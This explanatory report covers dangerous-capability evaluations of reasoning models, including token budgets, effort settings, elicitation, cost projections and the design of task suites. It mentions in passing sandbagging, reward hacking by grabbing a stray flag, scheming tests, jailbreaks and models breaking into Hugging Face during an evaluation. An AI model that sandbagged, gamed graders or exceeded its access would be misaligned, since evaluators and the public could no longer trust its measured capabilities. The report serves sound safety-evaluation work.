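# Capability evaluations for reasoning models: measuring high-risk capability across task difficulty and reasoning effort

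## What a capability test of a reasoning model measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the production of a pathogen. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed adding such tests to the ordinary checks that developers run on their models. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and they listed nine capabilities that could contribute to it, including cyber offence, weapons acquisition and the ability to build new AI systems.

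Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Such a framework typically sets *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards, and the evaluation provides evidence on whether a model has reached one. An ordinary benchmark usually measures whether a model can perform certain tasks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a dangerous-capability evaluation should assess how that performance changes a credible route to harm.

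### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation measures what someone can get a model to do when they try. A propensity evaluation, which Shevlane and colleagues call an alignment evaluation, measures whether the model is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. A model can have a capability that it is inclined not to use. *Thinking about propensity evaluations* gives the example of GPT-3.5, which usually declined requests for harmful content but produced it once a user "jailbroke" it, meaning they used a crafted prompt to get around its training.

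Both kinds of test can cover the same behaviour. When the testing organisation Apollo Research tested a model for scheming (covertly working against the people in charge of it), it prompted the model to misbehave. The forum post *OpenAI o1* points out that this tested whether the model *could* scheme, not whether it would do so unprompted.

Evaluators test capability separately because even a model that normally refuses harmful requests could be misused or misaligned. Shevlane and colleagues suggest the heuristic of treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Capability tests are based on the same assumption, so refusals interfere with the measurement. If a model declines a task and the evaluator records a failure, the score partly reflects the model's propensity to refuse and understates its capability.

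### How models came to trade computation for accuracy

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words. It produces them one at a time, and each new token takes another round of computation, so a model that writes more computes more. *Inference compute* is the computation used to run a model, as opposed to training it. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens or dollars.

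OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. The training method was reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes two plots of o1's accuracy on a hard school mathematics exam. Accuracy rises smoothly with the compute used in training in one plot, and with the compute used in answering in the other. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. OpenAI stated that it had tested o1 at the maximal setting for answering compute unless it specified otherwise, and readers needed to know that setting to interpret the scores.

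*Reasoning models* are language models that have learned in training to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and to use more of it on harder problems. They are now the norm. Users cannot turn reasoning off in some recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, according to the *Reasoning* page of the manual for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

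*Reasoning tokens* are the text a model produces while thinking. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, shows a sample request that used 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning and 162 were everything else. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning from the user but charges for it as output, and a hard problem can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

### One run, step by step

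Most tests of cyber capability require a series of actions rather than a single answer, which would prove little. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, a computer system with a deliberate weakness and a secret string, the flag, hidden behind it. The talk *Dangerous Capability Evals* explains that people designed these challenges mainly for entertainment and training. AISI's *Setting Limits*, another page of the Inspect manual, uses one as its running example, in which the model gets a command line inside an isolated environment.

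A language model cannot type into a command line on its own. It needs a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, manages its memory and passes it the results of its actions. To act, the model writes a *tool call*, text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it ("run this command"). The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt at a task, including all the reasoning, tool calls and submissions.

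Here is a short successful trajectory, with invented numbers:

| Model call | Input tokens | Reasoning tokens | Tool call or answer | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Lists the files on the server | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 2. Prints the login script | 2,000 | 300 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 3. Finds a flaw in the script and exploits it | 4,000 | 5,000 | 400 | 13,400 |
| 4. Submits the flag | 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 23,700 |

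The input column grows because the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every call, including the output of earlier commands. This scaffold also resends the earlier reasoning, which not every set-up does. The model wrote 6,700 tokens, 6,000 of them reasoning, but the trajectory used 23,700. On a run of several hundred calls, the difference can become very large.

At the end, a *grader* checks the result. For a capture-the-flag task, it can compare the submitted string with the true flag. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent evaluation tests the scaffold and the model together, so a pass or fail applies to the combination.

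### Effort setting, reasoning cap and token budget

Reports on reasoning models often don't distinguish between three quantities that control how much computation a model may use. Two of them are commonly called a "budget," which adds to the confusion.

The *effort setting* is a developer's named control, such as low, medium, high or max, that guides how much the model reasons in each call. It does not fix the amount, so readers cannot tell from the setting alone how much reasoning took place. Calls 2 and 3 in the table could have run at the same setting, even though one used 300 reasoning tokens and the other used 5,000. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the control as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and adds that on Claude models it also affects tool calls and replies, with fewer and terser tool calls at lower effort. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the setting works as a ceiling,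 as AISI notes, so a prompt the model judges easy may get no reasoning even at high effort.

A *reasoning cap* is the maximum number of reasoning tokens a model may produce in one call. Claude models up to version 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 accept such a cap. When a user of Inspect requests "high" effort from these models, the software sets the cap to 16,000 tokens. Anthropic and Google have since deprecated the control in favour of effort settings, and Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject it. Newer models still accept a cap on the total output of a call, which includes both reasoning and reply. If this cap is too low, the call can end before the model finishes reasoning. A cap of 4,000 tokens would have stopped call 3 above before the model had written any command. OpenAI warns programmers that such a call can cost money without producing a visible answer.

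The *token budget* is the cap on all the tokens (input, output and reasoning) that one attempt may use over its whole trajectory, however many calls it makes. Inspect counts every token by default, but AISI also lets an evaluator count only output, or count input at a tenth of its size. The run in the table uses 23,700 tokens under the default rule, 6,700 if only output counts, and 8,400 if input counts at a tenth. A limit of 10,000 would let the run finish under either of the last two rules, but under the default rule it would end the run before the model could submit the flag.

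McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report all three quantities in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. In their main experiment, they ran OpenAI's models at high effort and Anthropic's at xhigh, allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, and gave each trajectory a total of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. These settings are not interchangeable. A larger token budget allows more steps, but not longer thinking within a step. Raising the effort without raising the token budget can even make results worse, because the model may use up its tokens in fewer steps and run out before it finishes.

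### Why a score is normally a lower bound

Success on a capability test is more informative than failure. If the model captures the flag, it can do so at least sometimes with the setup it was given, whereas a failure shows only that it did not succeed with that setup and that amount of compute.

It can be put more exactly. Let $p(s,b)$ be the probability that the model completes a task in set-up $s$ (the prompt, tools, scaffold and effort setting) with token budget $b$. For someone who can afford up to $B$ tokens, the model's capability on the task is the best that any available set-up can achieve:

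$$C(B) = \max_{s,\; b \le B} \; p(s,b).$$

A test tries one set-up and one budget, or at most a few. Whatever success rate it truly measures cannot exceed $C(B)$, and it will fall short if a better prompt or a longer run would have helped. So a measured score is normally a lower bound on capability. (The estimate from a handful of runs can of course land above the true rate by chance, which is a separate, statistical problem.)

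A model can fail a task for reasons other than inability. It may have refused, a tool may have crashed, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. The task itself may be impossible. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model scores 0% over many attempts, the cause is usually a broken task. The budget may also have run out. Under a 12,000-token budget, the example run would have ended after call 3, with the model one step from success. A failure caused by the budget running out is a *censored failure*, and it does not show that the model could not do the task. Inspect still scores such runs, nearly always as incorrect, so a plain success rate mixes them with attempts in which the model was stuck. Because of censoring, AISI treats a score that is still rising at the budget limit as a lower bound in its budget study, *More compute, more capability*.

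Safety decisions often rely on failed attempts, but these don't prove that a model lacks a capability. A developer who wants to release a model would like to show that it cannot do something dangerous, and failed attempts are most of the available evidence. This problem has existed since the first reasoning models. *OpenAI o1* quotes METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, as saying that it could not confidently put an upper bound on the o1 models' capabilities in the time it had with them. Failures are still evidence, and they are stronger evidence when the tasks are sound, the token budget is generous, and someone has worked hard to make the model succeed. Repetition alone adds less, since a thousand attempts limited to 12,000 tokens each could all fail on a task that needs 24,000.

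The bound also has exceptions, cases in which a score comes out *higher* than the capability it is supposed to measure.

Lucky guesses are the simplest way for a test score to overstate a model's capability. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 55%. Retries make this worse. Evaluators often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. Ten blind guesses at a four-option question give a pass@10 of about 94%. One advantage of capture-the-flag tasks is that the flag can be a long random string, which a model has almost no chance of guessing.

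Leaked answers are harder to detect. If a task or its solution was in the model's training data or can be found online, the model can succeed by recalling the answer or looking it up. That success is weak evidence of how it would do on a new problem of the same difficulty.

A model can also cheat by satisfying the grader without doing the task, which is commonly called "reward hacking". OpenAI mentioned instances of it when it announced o1, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Suppose the builder of the example task left a copy of the flag in a readable settings file, and the model passes by finding and submitting it. This shows some skill, since real intruders also look for stray secrets, but it isn't evidence that the model can exploit a flawed login script. The grader receives the same string either way, so someone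 has to read the successful trajectories to see how the model got it.

### The three things that vary

A given model's score depends on how hard the tasks are, how much compute the model gets and how well the evaluator has drawn out what it can do.

Evaluators often measure a task's difficulty by the time a skilled human would take to complete it. They can then summarise a model by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The model's score could also change considerably with inference compute, which can vary over several orders of magnitude, so evaluators need scores at more than one compute budget. A *capability curve* plots these scores against the inference compute the model was allowed.

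*Elicitation*, getting a model to show its full capability on a task, is the hardest of the three to quantify. It includes the choice of prompt, tools and scaffold, and a small defect in any of them can look like a limit of the model. In the example run, the login script was 1,600 tokens long. A scaffold that truncated every command's output at 1,000 tokens would have removed the end of the script, possibly including the flaw. The model might then have failed to find the flaw and given up well within its budget, and the run would have looked like an ordinary failure in the log.

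## Deciding what the result must show, and for whose budget

A score of 30% on a set of hacking tasks can support several conclusions. The evaluator has to decide beforehand which one to test for, because that determines how much compute and elicitation the test needs. A developer may want to show that its model is below a capability threshold, or find out whether it is more capable than its predecessor. A government may want to know whether a criminal group could do serious harm with the model.

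### Three claims and what each requires

The claim that a model is *below a threshold* is the hardest to support, because it covers everyone who might use the model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cyber capability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* if it can independently find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. To show that a model falls short of this level, the evaluator needs a budget at least as large as any user would spend, elicitation at least as good as theirs, and some margin for later improvements in methods.

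Abandoning the claim that a model is below a threshold takes much less evidence than supporting it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that preliminary results for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It did not classify the model as Critical until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

To show that a model is *better than its predecessor*, it matters more to test both under equal conditions than under maximal ones. If the older model was thoroughly evaluated and the new one is no better, the developer can reuse much of the earlier work. Equal conditions are hard to arrange. "High" effort can mean different amounts of reasoning on two models, so the evaluator should equalise tokens or dollars and state which. A scaffold tuned for the older model can also limit the newer one's performance.

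A comparison at one small budget can miss most of the difference between two models. AISI and the security company Irregular tested older and newer models on private cyber tasks, and the newer ones kept improving at high budgets, where the older ones improved less. Suppose an old model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and 35% with 50 million, while a new one scores 34% and 55%. The gap is 4 points at the small budget and 20 at the large one. Evaluators who call the new model "only slightly better" therefore have to say at what budget.

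The third claim is that *a given actor could do harm with the model*. CSIS asks what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish, and counts the model as a possible actor. The evaluator has to specify the actor's money, skill, time and access, and run the test within those limits. More elicitation isn't always better. If professional penetration testers steer the model to the flag, the result is poor evidence of what a novice could do with it. The evaluator also needs to know what the same actor could do without the model, or they will credit the model with the actor's own skill.

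When the actor is the model itself, the relevant budget is whatever its developer lets it use. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in July 2026 were running on OpenAI's compute, so a test that assumed a petty criminal's budget would have been wrong for that risk.

### What an attempt costs

Suppose a model costs \$4 per million input tokens and \$20 per million output tokens (illustrative prices). A single attempt uses its full budget of 50 million tokens, and 10% of them are output, including reasoning. The 45 million input tokens cost \$180 and the 5 million output tokens cost \$100, so the attempt costs \$280. Ten attempts cost \$2,800.

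This calculation leaves out any caching discount. Most of the input is resent conversation, and providers often charge less for text they have already processed. If nine-tenths of the input were billed at a tenth of the list price, the attempt would cost about \$134. The same token budget can therefore cost different amounts, so an evaluator who wants to compare the test with what an attacker could afford should record both tokens and dollars.

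The attacker also needs to spend less than the evaluator, because breaking into one system only requires paying for attempts on that system. An evaluator who runs 100 tasks with ten attempts at each pays \$280,000 to test one model at one effort setting. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that tests of security skills are becoming too expensive to build and run as they consume more compute.

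### The dispute over large budgets

Several writers argue that safety testers should report how much inference compute (also called test-time compute) they used and project what would happen with more. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Noam Brown of OpenAI argues that single-number benchmarks hide trends that matter for safety. He proposes capability curves and wants safety frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use".

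Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) explains why ordinary use is a poor guide to this. A user can spend extra inference compute on a few chosen tasks, whereas extra training compute raises the cost of every task. Someone who cares about only a few tasks could therefore use far more compute on them, and Ord mentions a factor of 100,000. A person seeking information about chemical or biological weapons is in this position, because they need only a few very good answers and don't have to pay for high performance at scale.

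In the Hugging Face article *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, Tommaso Cerruti argues that a rational adversary will spend heavily if the potential payoff justifies it. If a successful attack would bring a \$1 million ransom, the attacker should be willing to pay \$280 for an attempt with any chance of success above 0.028%. Cerruti recommends assessing risk at several levels of adversarial effort and labelling each safety claim with the conditions under which it holds.

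Few people would object to stating the compute. Projecting it is more contentious, and there is a good case against very large budgets.

No real actor has unlimited money, and when the budget is large enough, an evaluation's result depends as much on the spending as on the model. Suppose a weak model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of completing some attack. A thousand independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success and cost \$280,000. The same money would hire a security specialist at \$150 an hour for almost a working year. If evaluators record that success as a dangerous capability, weak models will start to cross thresholds, and developers will put burdensome restrictions on systems that barely change what anyone can do.

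The actors with the most money also tend to need the model least, since a state that can spend millions on inference can also employ skilled hackers. Repeated attempts are more useful in a test than in real use, because the grader identifies the one success in a thousand. A real attacker's 999 failures may alert the defenders, and someone with a thousand candidate laboratory protocols has no easy way to find the one that works. Ord notes that current methods of scaling inference often reach plateaus that no amount of further compute will overcome, although companies keep finding ways to delay them.

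The reply is that budgets which look extravagant now may soon be ordinary. Here is the same 50-million-token attempt if the price of equivalent performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year:

| | One attempt | Ten attempts | Attempts that \$2,800 buys |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Now | \$280 | \$2,800 | 10 |
| After one year | \$28–56 | \$280–560 | 50–100 |
| After two years | \$2.80–11.20 | \$28–112 | 250–1,000 |

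At that rate, the thousand attempts that cost \$280,000 today would cost between \$2,800 and \$11,200 in two years. Ordinary actors could then afford them, not only the wealthy actor in the objection.

This reply has limits. Much of a fall in the price of a given level of performance comes from new, cheaper models, so the price of the tested model may fall much more slowly. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can also retest it as prices change, and restrict it if necessary. The reply is therefore strongest for open-weight models, which the developer cannot recall once it has published the weights.

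Bills for frontier models have risen despite the fall in prices. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rise to models completing longer tasks. It estimates that current frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share has not increased as models have improved. For tasks of that length, a model can therefore be dangerous on a budget far below a specialist's salary.

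The objection succeeds against unlimited budgets, but Brown asks only for realistic ones. An evaluator can meet both sides by naming an actor and a period. If the actor can spend $B$ today, prices fall by a factor $r$ each year, and the claim has to hold for $T$ years, the test should cover

$$B_{\text{test}} = B \times r^{T}$$

at today's prices. For an actor with \$2,800 and a claim that must last one year, that is \$14,000 to \$28,000 per target. For two years it is \$70,000 to \$280,000, which few evaluators could afford across a whole task set. They would have to run the high budgets on a few tasks and extrapolate for the rest.

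### Elicit at least as well as the strongest actor

An actor's resources include more than money. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the evaluator replaces each untrusted human or model with a *bounding adversary*, a substitute at least as dangerous as the original. If the substitute fails, the real actor should fail too.

A score is normally a lower bound on a model's capability, but it can still support a below-threshold claim if the evaluators get a result at least as good as the covered actors would. This depends on how the evaluators compare with those actors.

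In Redwood Research's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors plays the part of lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the likely lone attackers combined, and each is probably more skilled than those attackers. When outsiders publish a better scaffold or fine-tuning method, the red team can adopt it as easily as the terrorists can.

The comparison fails for a group that the evaluator can't outmatch. A developer that releases a model's weights would have to match the whole machine-learning research community, and Redwood Research thinks it probably can't. Redwood proposes testing for a fixed set of conditions, then either forecasting improvements or monitoring them and rerunning the evaluation when methods advance. This works only while the developer controls the weights.

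Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes how an adversary can improve an agent through fine-tuning or repeated queries, and gives an example that used eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, and cost about \$36. It concludes that the range of possible improvements is larger, and the improvements cheaper, than many people expect. If the actor can fine-tune the model and the evaluator only writes prompts, the evaluator isn't a bounding adversary, however many tokens the test allows.

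Redwood Research compares labour and skills, and for reasoning models the evaluator should also compare compute and access. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap, which they reach before they can finish a large evaluation. Even a skilled team in that position may have less opportunity than a patient attacker who pays for access. The team's failures are therefore weak support for a claim that covers such an attacker, though its successes still count in full.

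The model itself can also be the adversary if it might hide a capability in testing and use it later. Redwood Research calls elicitation against this risk "generalization-bounding", as opposed to "human-bounding". The evaluator has to argue that the model isn't sandbagging or that training has removed the behaviour, so hiring better attackers isn't enough.

### Using the cost of human labour as a yardstick

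An evaluator still needs a way to decide whether \$280 or \$28,000 is a reasonable amount to spend on a task. One way is to compare it with what a person would charge for the same result. METR (2026) formalised this comparison in July with its *expenditure horizon*, a measure for AI research and development.

Let $a(x)$ be the improvement an agent achieves on some problem by spending $x$ dollars, and $h(x)$ the improvement humans achieve with the same money. Agents tend to do better at small budgets and worse at large ones, so the two curves cross. The expenditure horizon is the amount $x^*$ at which they do:

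$$a(x^*) = h(x^*), \quad x^* > 0.$$

The agent yields more improvement than humans on budgets below $x^*$ and less on budgets above it. Suppose humans need \$2,500 for each 1% of improvement, and an agent gains 1% for its first \$500 and nothing afterwards. The agent's expenditure horizon is \$2,500, the amount humans need for the same 1%. The agent saves \$2,000 on that 1%, which METR treats as a separate quantity.

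METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup. At \$150 an hour, that is \$2,400, which METR rounded to \$2,500 and described as highly uncertain. It then started six long agent runs from the contest's 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds.

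After more than \$10,000 had been spent, the estimated horizons ranged from zero to about \$3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR remeasured the final versions they produced, because the models had been selecting lucky timings. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. It also notes that METR did not include several newer models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The results therefore show how the method works more than what frontier models can do.

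The runs also show that a token budget is too narrow for AI research. Each agent had continuous access to four nodes of H100 chips, and experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so a cap on tokens alone would have left most of the spending uncontrolled. METR makes a similar criticism of its own time-horizon method, which doesn't fully specify the budget for tokens or other resources. This gap matters little if the agent stops improving at a cost far below a human's, but it matters a lot if the agent is still improving when its cost matches a human's.

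The same reasoning can give a first budget for a cyber task, although METR did not design the measure for pass-or-fail tests. If a specialist would need 40 hours at \$150 an hour, the work would cost \$6,000, enough for 21 of the \$280 attempts. An evaluator who stops after three attempts has spent \$840, far less than the specialist would cost.

For some actors the budget should be even higher. The comparison assumes that they could hire the specialist, but a terrorist group may be unable to find a virologist at any wage. A model that costs ten times as much as an expert could still give such a group a capability it would otherwise lack. The expenditure horizon has other limits. It covers agents working alone, so it can miss what a person and a model could do together. It is also undefined once agents no longer fall behind humans at large budgets. In that case, METR suggests measuring the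 return on agent spending directly.

### What frameworks and the law ask for

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*). Under it, OpenAI treats "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound (quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI plans to combine cheap "Scalable Evaluations" with less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives". This suits reasoning models because a developer can run the cheap tests on every version and save the large budgets for a few.

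However, AI Lab Watch notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability evaluations. The framework commits OpenAI to treating results as lower bounds, but outsiders can't learn from that commitment how far OpenAI tried to raise the bound before making a decision. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

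OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that fall under the European Union's AI Act. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on specific legal compute thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet the Act's requirements for the most advanced models, and Ord reports that the code requires them to account for inference compute. He thinks regulators shouldn't accept an assessment based on a model's performance without reasoning if people could use the model with a lot of inference.

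The law leaves a gap earlier in the process, when it selects models for scrutiny. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of $10^{26}$. Neither threshold includes the compute that a user adds later. Ord gives the example of a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations that matches one trained with $10^{27}$ by using 10,000 times more inference.

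The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that using a tenth of the training compute requires about 25 times as much inference compute. At that rate, Ord's 1,000-fold reduction in training compute would require roughly 16,000 times as much inference, a bit more than he assumed. Inference doesn't replace training equally well everywhere, since larger models gain more from each inference token on hard, long tasks, and models with more training score higher at any inference budget. Training compute is therefore still a useful first filter, but a model below the training threshold could be dangerous in the hands of someone willing to pay for enough inference on a few hard tasks. Ord points out that the EU's AI Office can also designate a model on the basis of its capabilities, though that power is useful only if someone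 has tested the model at a high enough inference budget.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish a model's safety results in a *system card* released with the model. According to METR, the cards for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both include AI research benchmarks with a pass mark based on the average time a human needs to reach a given score. Such a pass mark shows whether the model matched a human's result, but not whether the run cost \$50 or \$5,000, or whether the model was still improving when the run ended. METR therefore recommends publishing continuous scores with the whole curve of performance against cost.

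The Mythos Preview card also reports an Anthropic survey in which four of 18 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher if engineers had three months to improve its scaffold. METR considers such answers hard to interpret as measurements. But the question specifies how much more elicitation work engineers would do, which a benchmark score alone leaves out.

A reader can judge a below-threshold claim only if the developer gives the effort setting, the token budget, the number of attempts, the cost, the elicitation work and the actors covered. A sufficient disclosure could be short, as in this example with invented results: "At maximum effort, with 50 million tokens per attempt and ten attempts per task (\$2,800 at list prices), the model solved none of our 20 hardest tasks. Four specialists spent three weeks on prompts, tools and fine-tuning. We rely on this result for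 attackers without access to the weights who spend up to \$500 per target, until October 2027." If prices fall fivefold in a year, \$500 will buy as much compute as \$2,500 does today, which the test covers. If they fall tenfold, it will buy as much as \$5,000 does today, and the developer would have to test at a higher budget or let the claim expire sooner.

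## Building a task set that spans easy to very hard

A set of tasks, or *suite*, can locate the limit of a model's capability only if the model solves some tasks and fails others. Otherwise, evaluators learn only that the limit is somewhere below the easiest task or above the hardest. Evaluators want to use one suite on several generations of models, so the hardest tasks have to be well beyond what current models can do.

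Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe a suite of this kind that they assembled at METR. It has 170 tasks, mostly from three collections: 66 very short tasks, 97 longer ones from a set called HCAST, and seven AI research problems from a set called RE-Bench. These five examples show the range:

| Task | Time for a skilled human |
|---|---:|
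| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Write custom GPU code that makes a trading simulator 30 times faster | 8 hours |

The suite has few tasks between about 15 seconds and four minutes. If a model's limit falls in that gap, the researchers cannot measure it precisely.

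### Tasks that a program can grade

An HCAST task consists of written instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a scoring function. In cyber offence, the scoring function can check for a flag, and in software it can run tests on the model's code. In AI research, it usually measures how good the result is. One RE-Bench task is to write fast GPU code for a standard calculation, and the score is the logarithm of the running time. To convert such scores into passes and failures, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

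Automatic grading makes repeated runs cheap, but it limits what the tasks can be like. The METR tasks rarely punish a single mistake, and no other agents act in the environment. The researchers rated the longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. The grading itself can also be too lenient. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measured performance of AI agents drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of leaving it to an algorithm. (Many biology and chemistry tests need expert graders anyway, because no program can check the answers.)

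Writing many questions and keeping only those that current models fail produces hard tasks, but the models used as the filter then score badly by construction, which biases any comparison with humans. Humanity's Last Exam selected its expert-level questions this way. Kwa and colleagues avoided this bias in their shortest tasks by writing them before running any model on them.

### Timing skilled humans

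METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person by paying professionals, called *baseliners*, to attempt it. The 2025 suite drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The baseliners averaged about five years of relevant experience. On HCAST, they worked in the same environment as the AI agents, had their screens and audio recorded to prevent cheating, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners.

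Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours, and a fourth gives up after 10. METR rates the task by the geometric mean of the successful times:

$$(2 \times 4 \times 8)^{1/3} = 4 \text{ hours}.$$

The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the rating. The rating leaves out the fourth attempt, which is the human equivalent of a censored failure, even though ten hours without success is evidence that the task is long.

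In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher Rein mentions survival analysis as a way to include such attempts. Medical researchers use it for patients whose outcome they haven't yet seen. In the simplest version, the evaluator assumes the chance of finishing is the same in every hour and estimates the average time by dividing the total hours worked by the number of successes. In the example, that gives 24/3 = 8 hours, compared with 14/3 ≈ 4.7 if the evaluator ignores the fourth person.

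METR left out failed attempts by baseliners because it would have needed more attempts at each task to use them well, and because many of the failures seemed to have little to do with the task's difficulty. Some baseliners lacked the expertise, and others apparently got bored or were interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged people to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

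Still, dropping the baseliners' failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes models look less capable. Underestimating capability is dangerous in a safety test. The problem is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed.

The choice of people to time matters even more. Kwa and colleagues took real repair jobs from one of METR's code repositories and compared the repository's maintainers with outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One job, which needed only simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never completed it in about 30 runs. Across the jobs, contractor time predicted the models' results reasonably well and maintainer time did not, probably because models and contractors both lacked the maintainers' knowledge of the project. So calling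 something a "one-hour task" means little unless the evaluator states who was timed.

For many long tasks, nobody has measured how long a person takes. When METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, it included 31 rated at eight hours or more. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) states that METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite and relied on expert estimates for the others. The difficulty ratings are therefore least certain for the hardest tasks, where they matter most for evaluating the strongest models.

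### Other measures of difficulty, and where they disagree

An evaluator can avoid timing anyone by looking at which models solve a task. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, uses this information to estimate the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model solves a task is

$$P = \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{task}}\,(\eta_{\text{model}} - \alpha_{\text{task}})\big),$$

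where $\eta$ is the model's ability, $\alpha$ is the task's difficulty, and $\beta$ is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, which equals one half when ability and difficulty match.

Estimating task difficulty from model results takes little extra work once the runs exist, and it shows which tasks are most informative. But the estimates are meaningful only relative to the models tested, and adding a model can change all of them. If no model has solved a task, the results don't show whether it is slightly too hard or impossible. METR instead sets each task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it, and bases its time-horizon formula on that value.

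Having experts rate task difficulty takes even less work. AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them a year later. The levels only rank tasks by difficulty, so nobody can tell from them whether the step from practitioner to expert is larger than the step from apprentice to practitioner.

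The number of actions a task requires is another candidate. Rein thinks it may be close to what METR wants to measure, but calls the idea "mushy" because actions are hard to define. Scanning a network could count as one action or as several hundred.

Kwa and colleagues found that models' average success fell steadily as the logarithm of human time rose, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect fit). Individual tasks can still be much harder or easier for models than expected from their human time. Two of the hardest for their length asked the model to guess a hidden function when each probe counted against it, and models often couldn't tell whether their guess was right.

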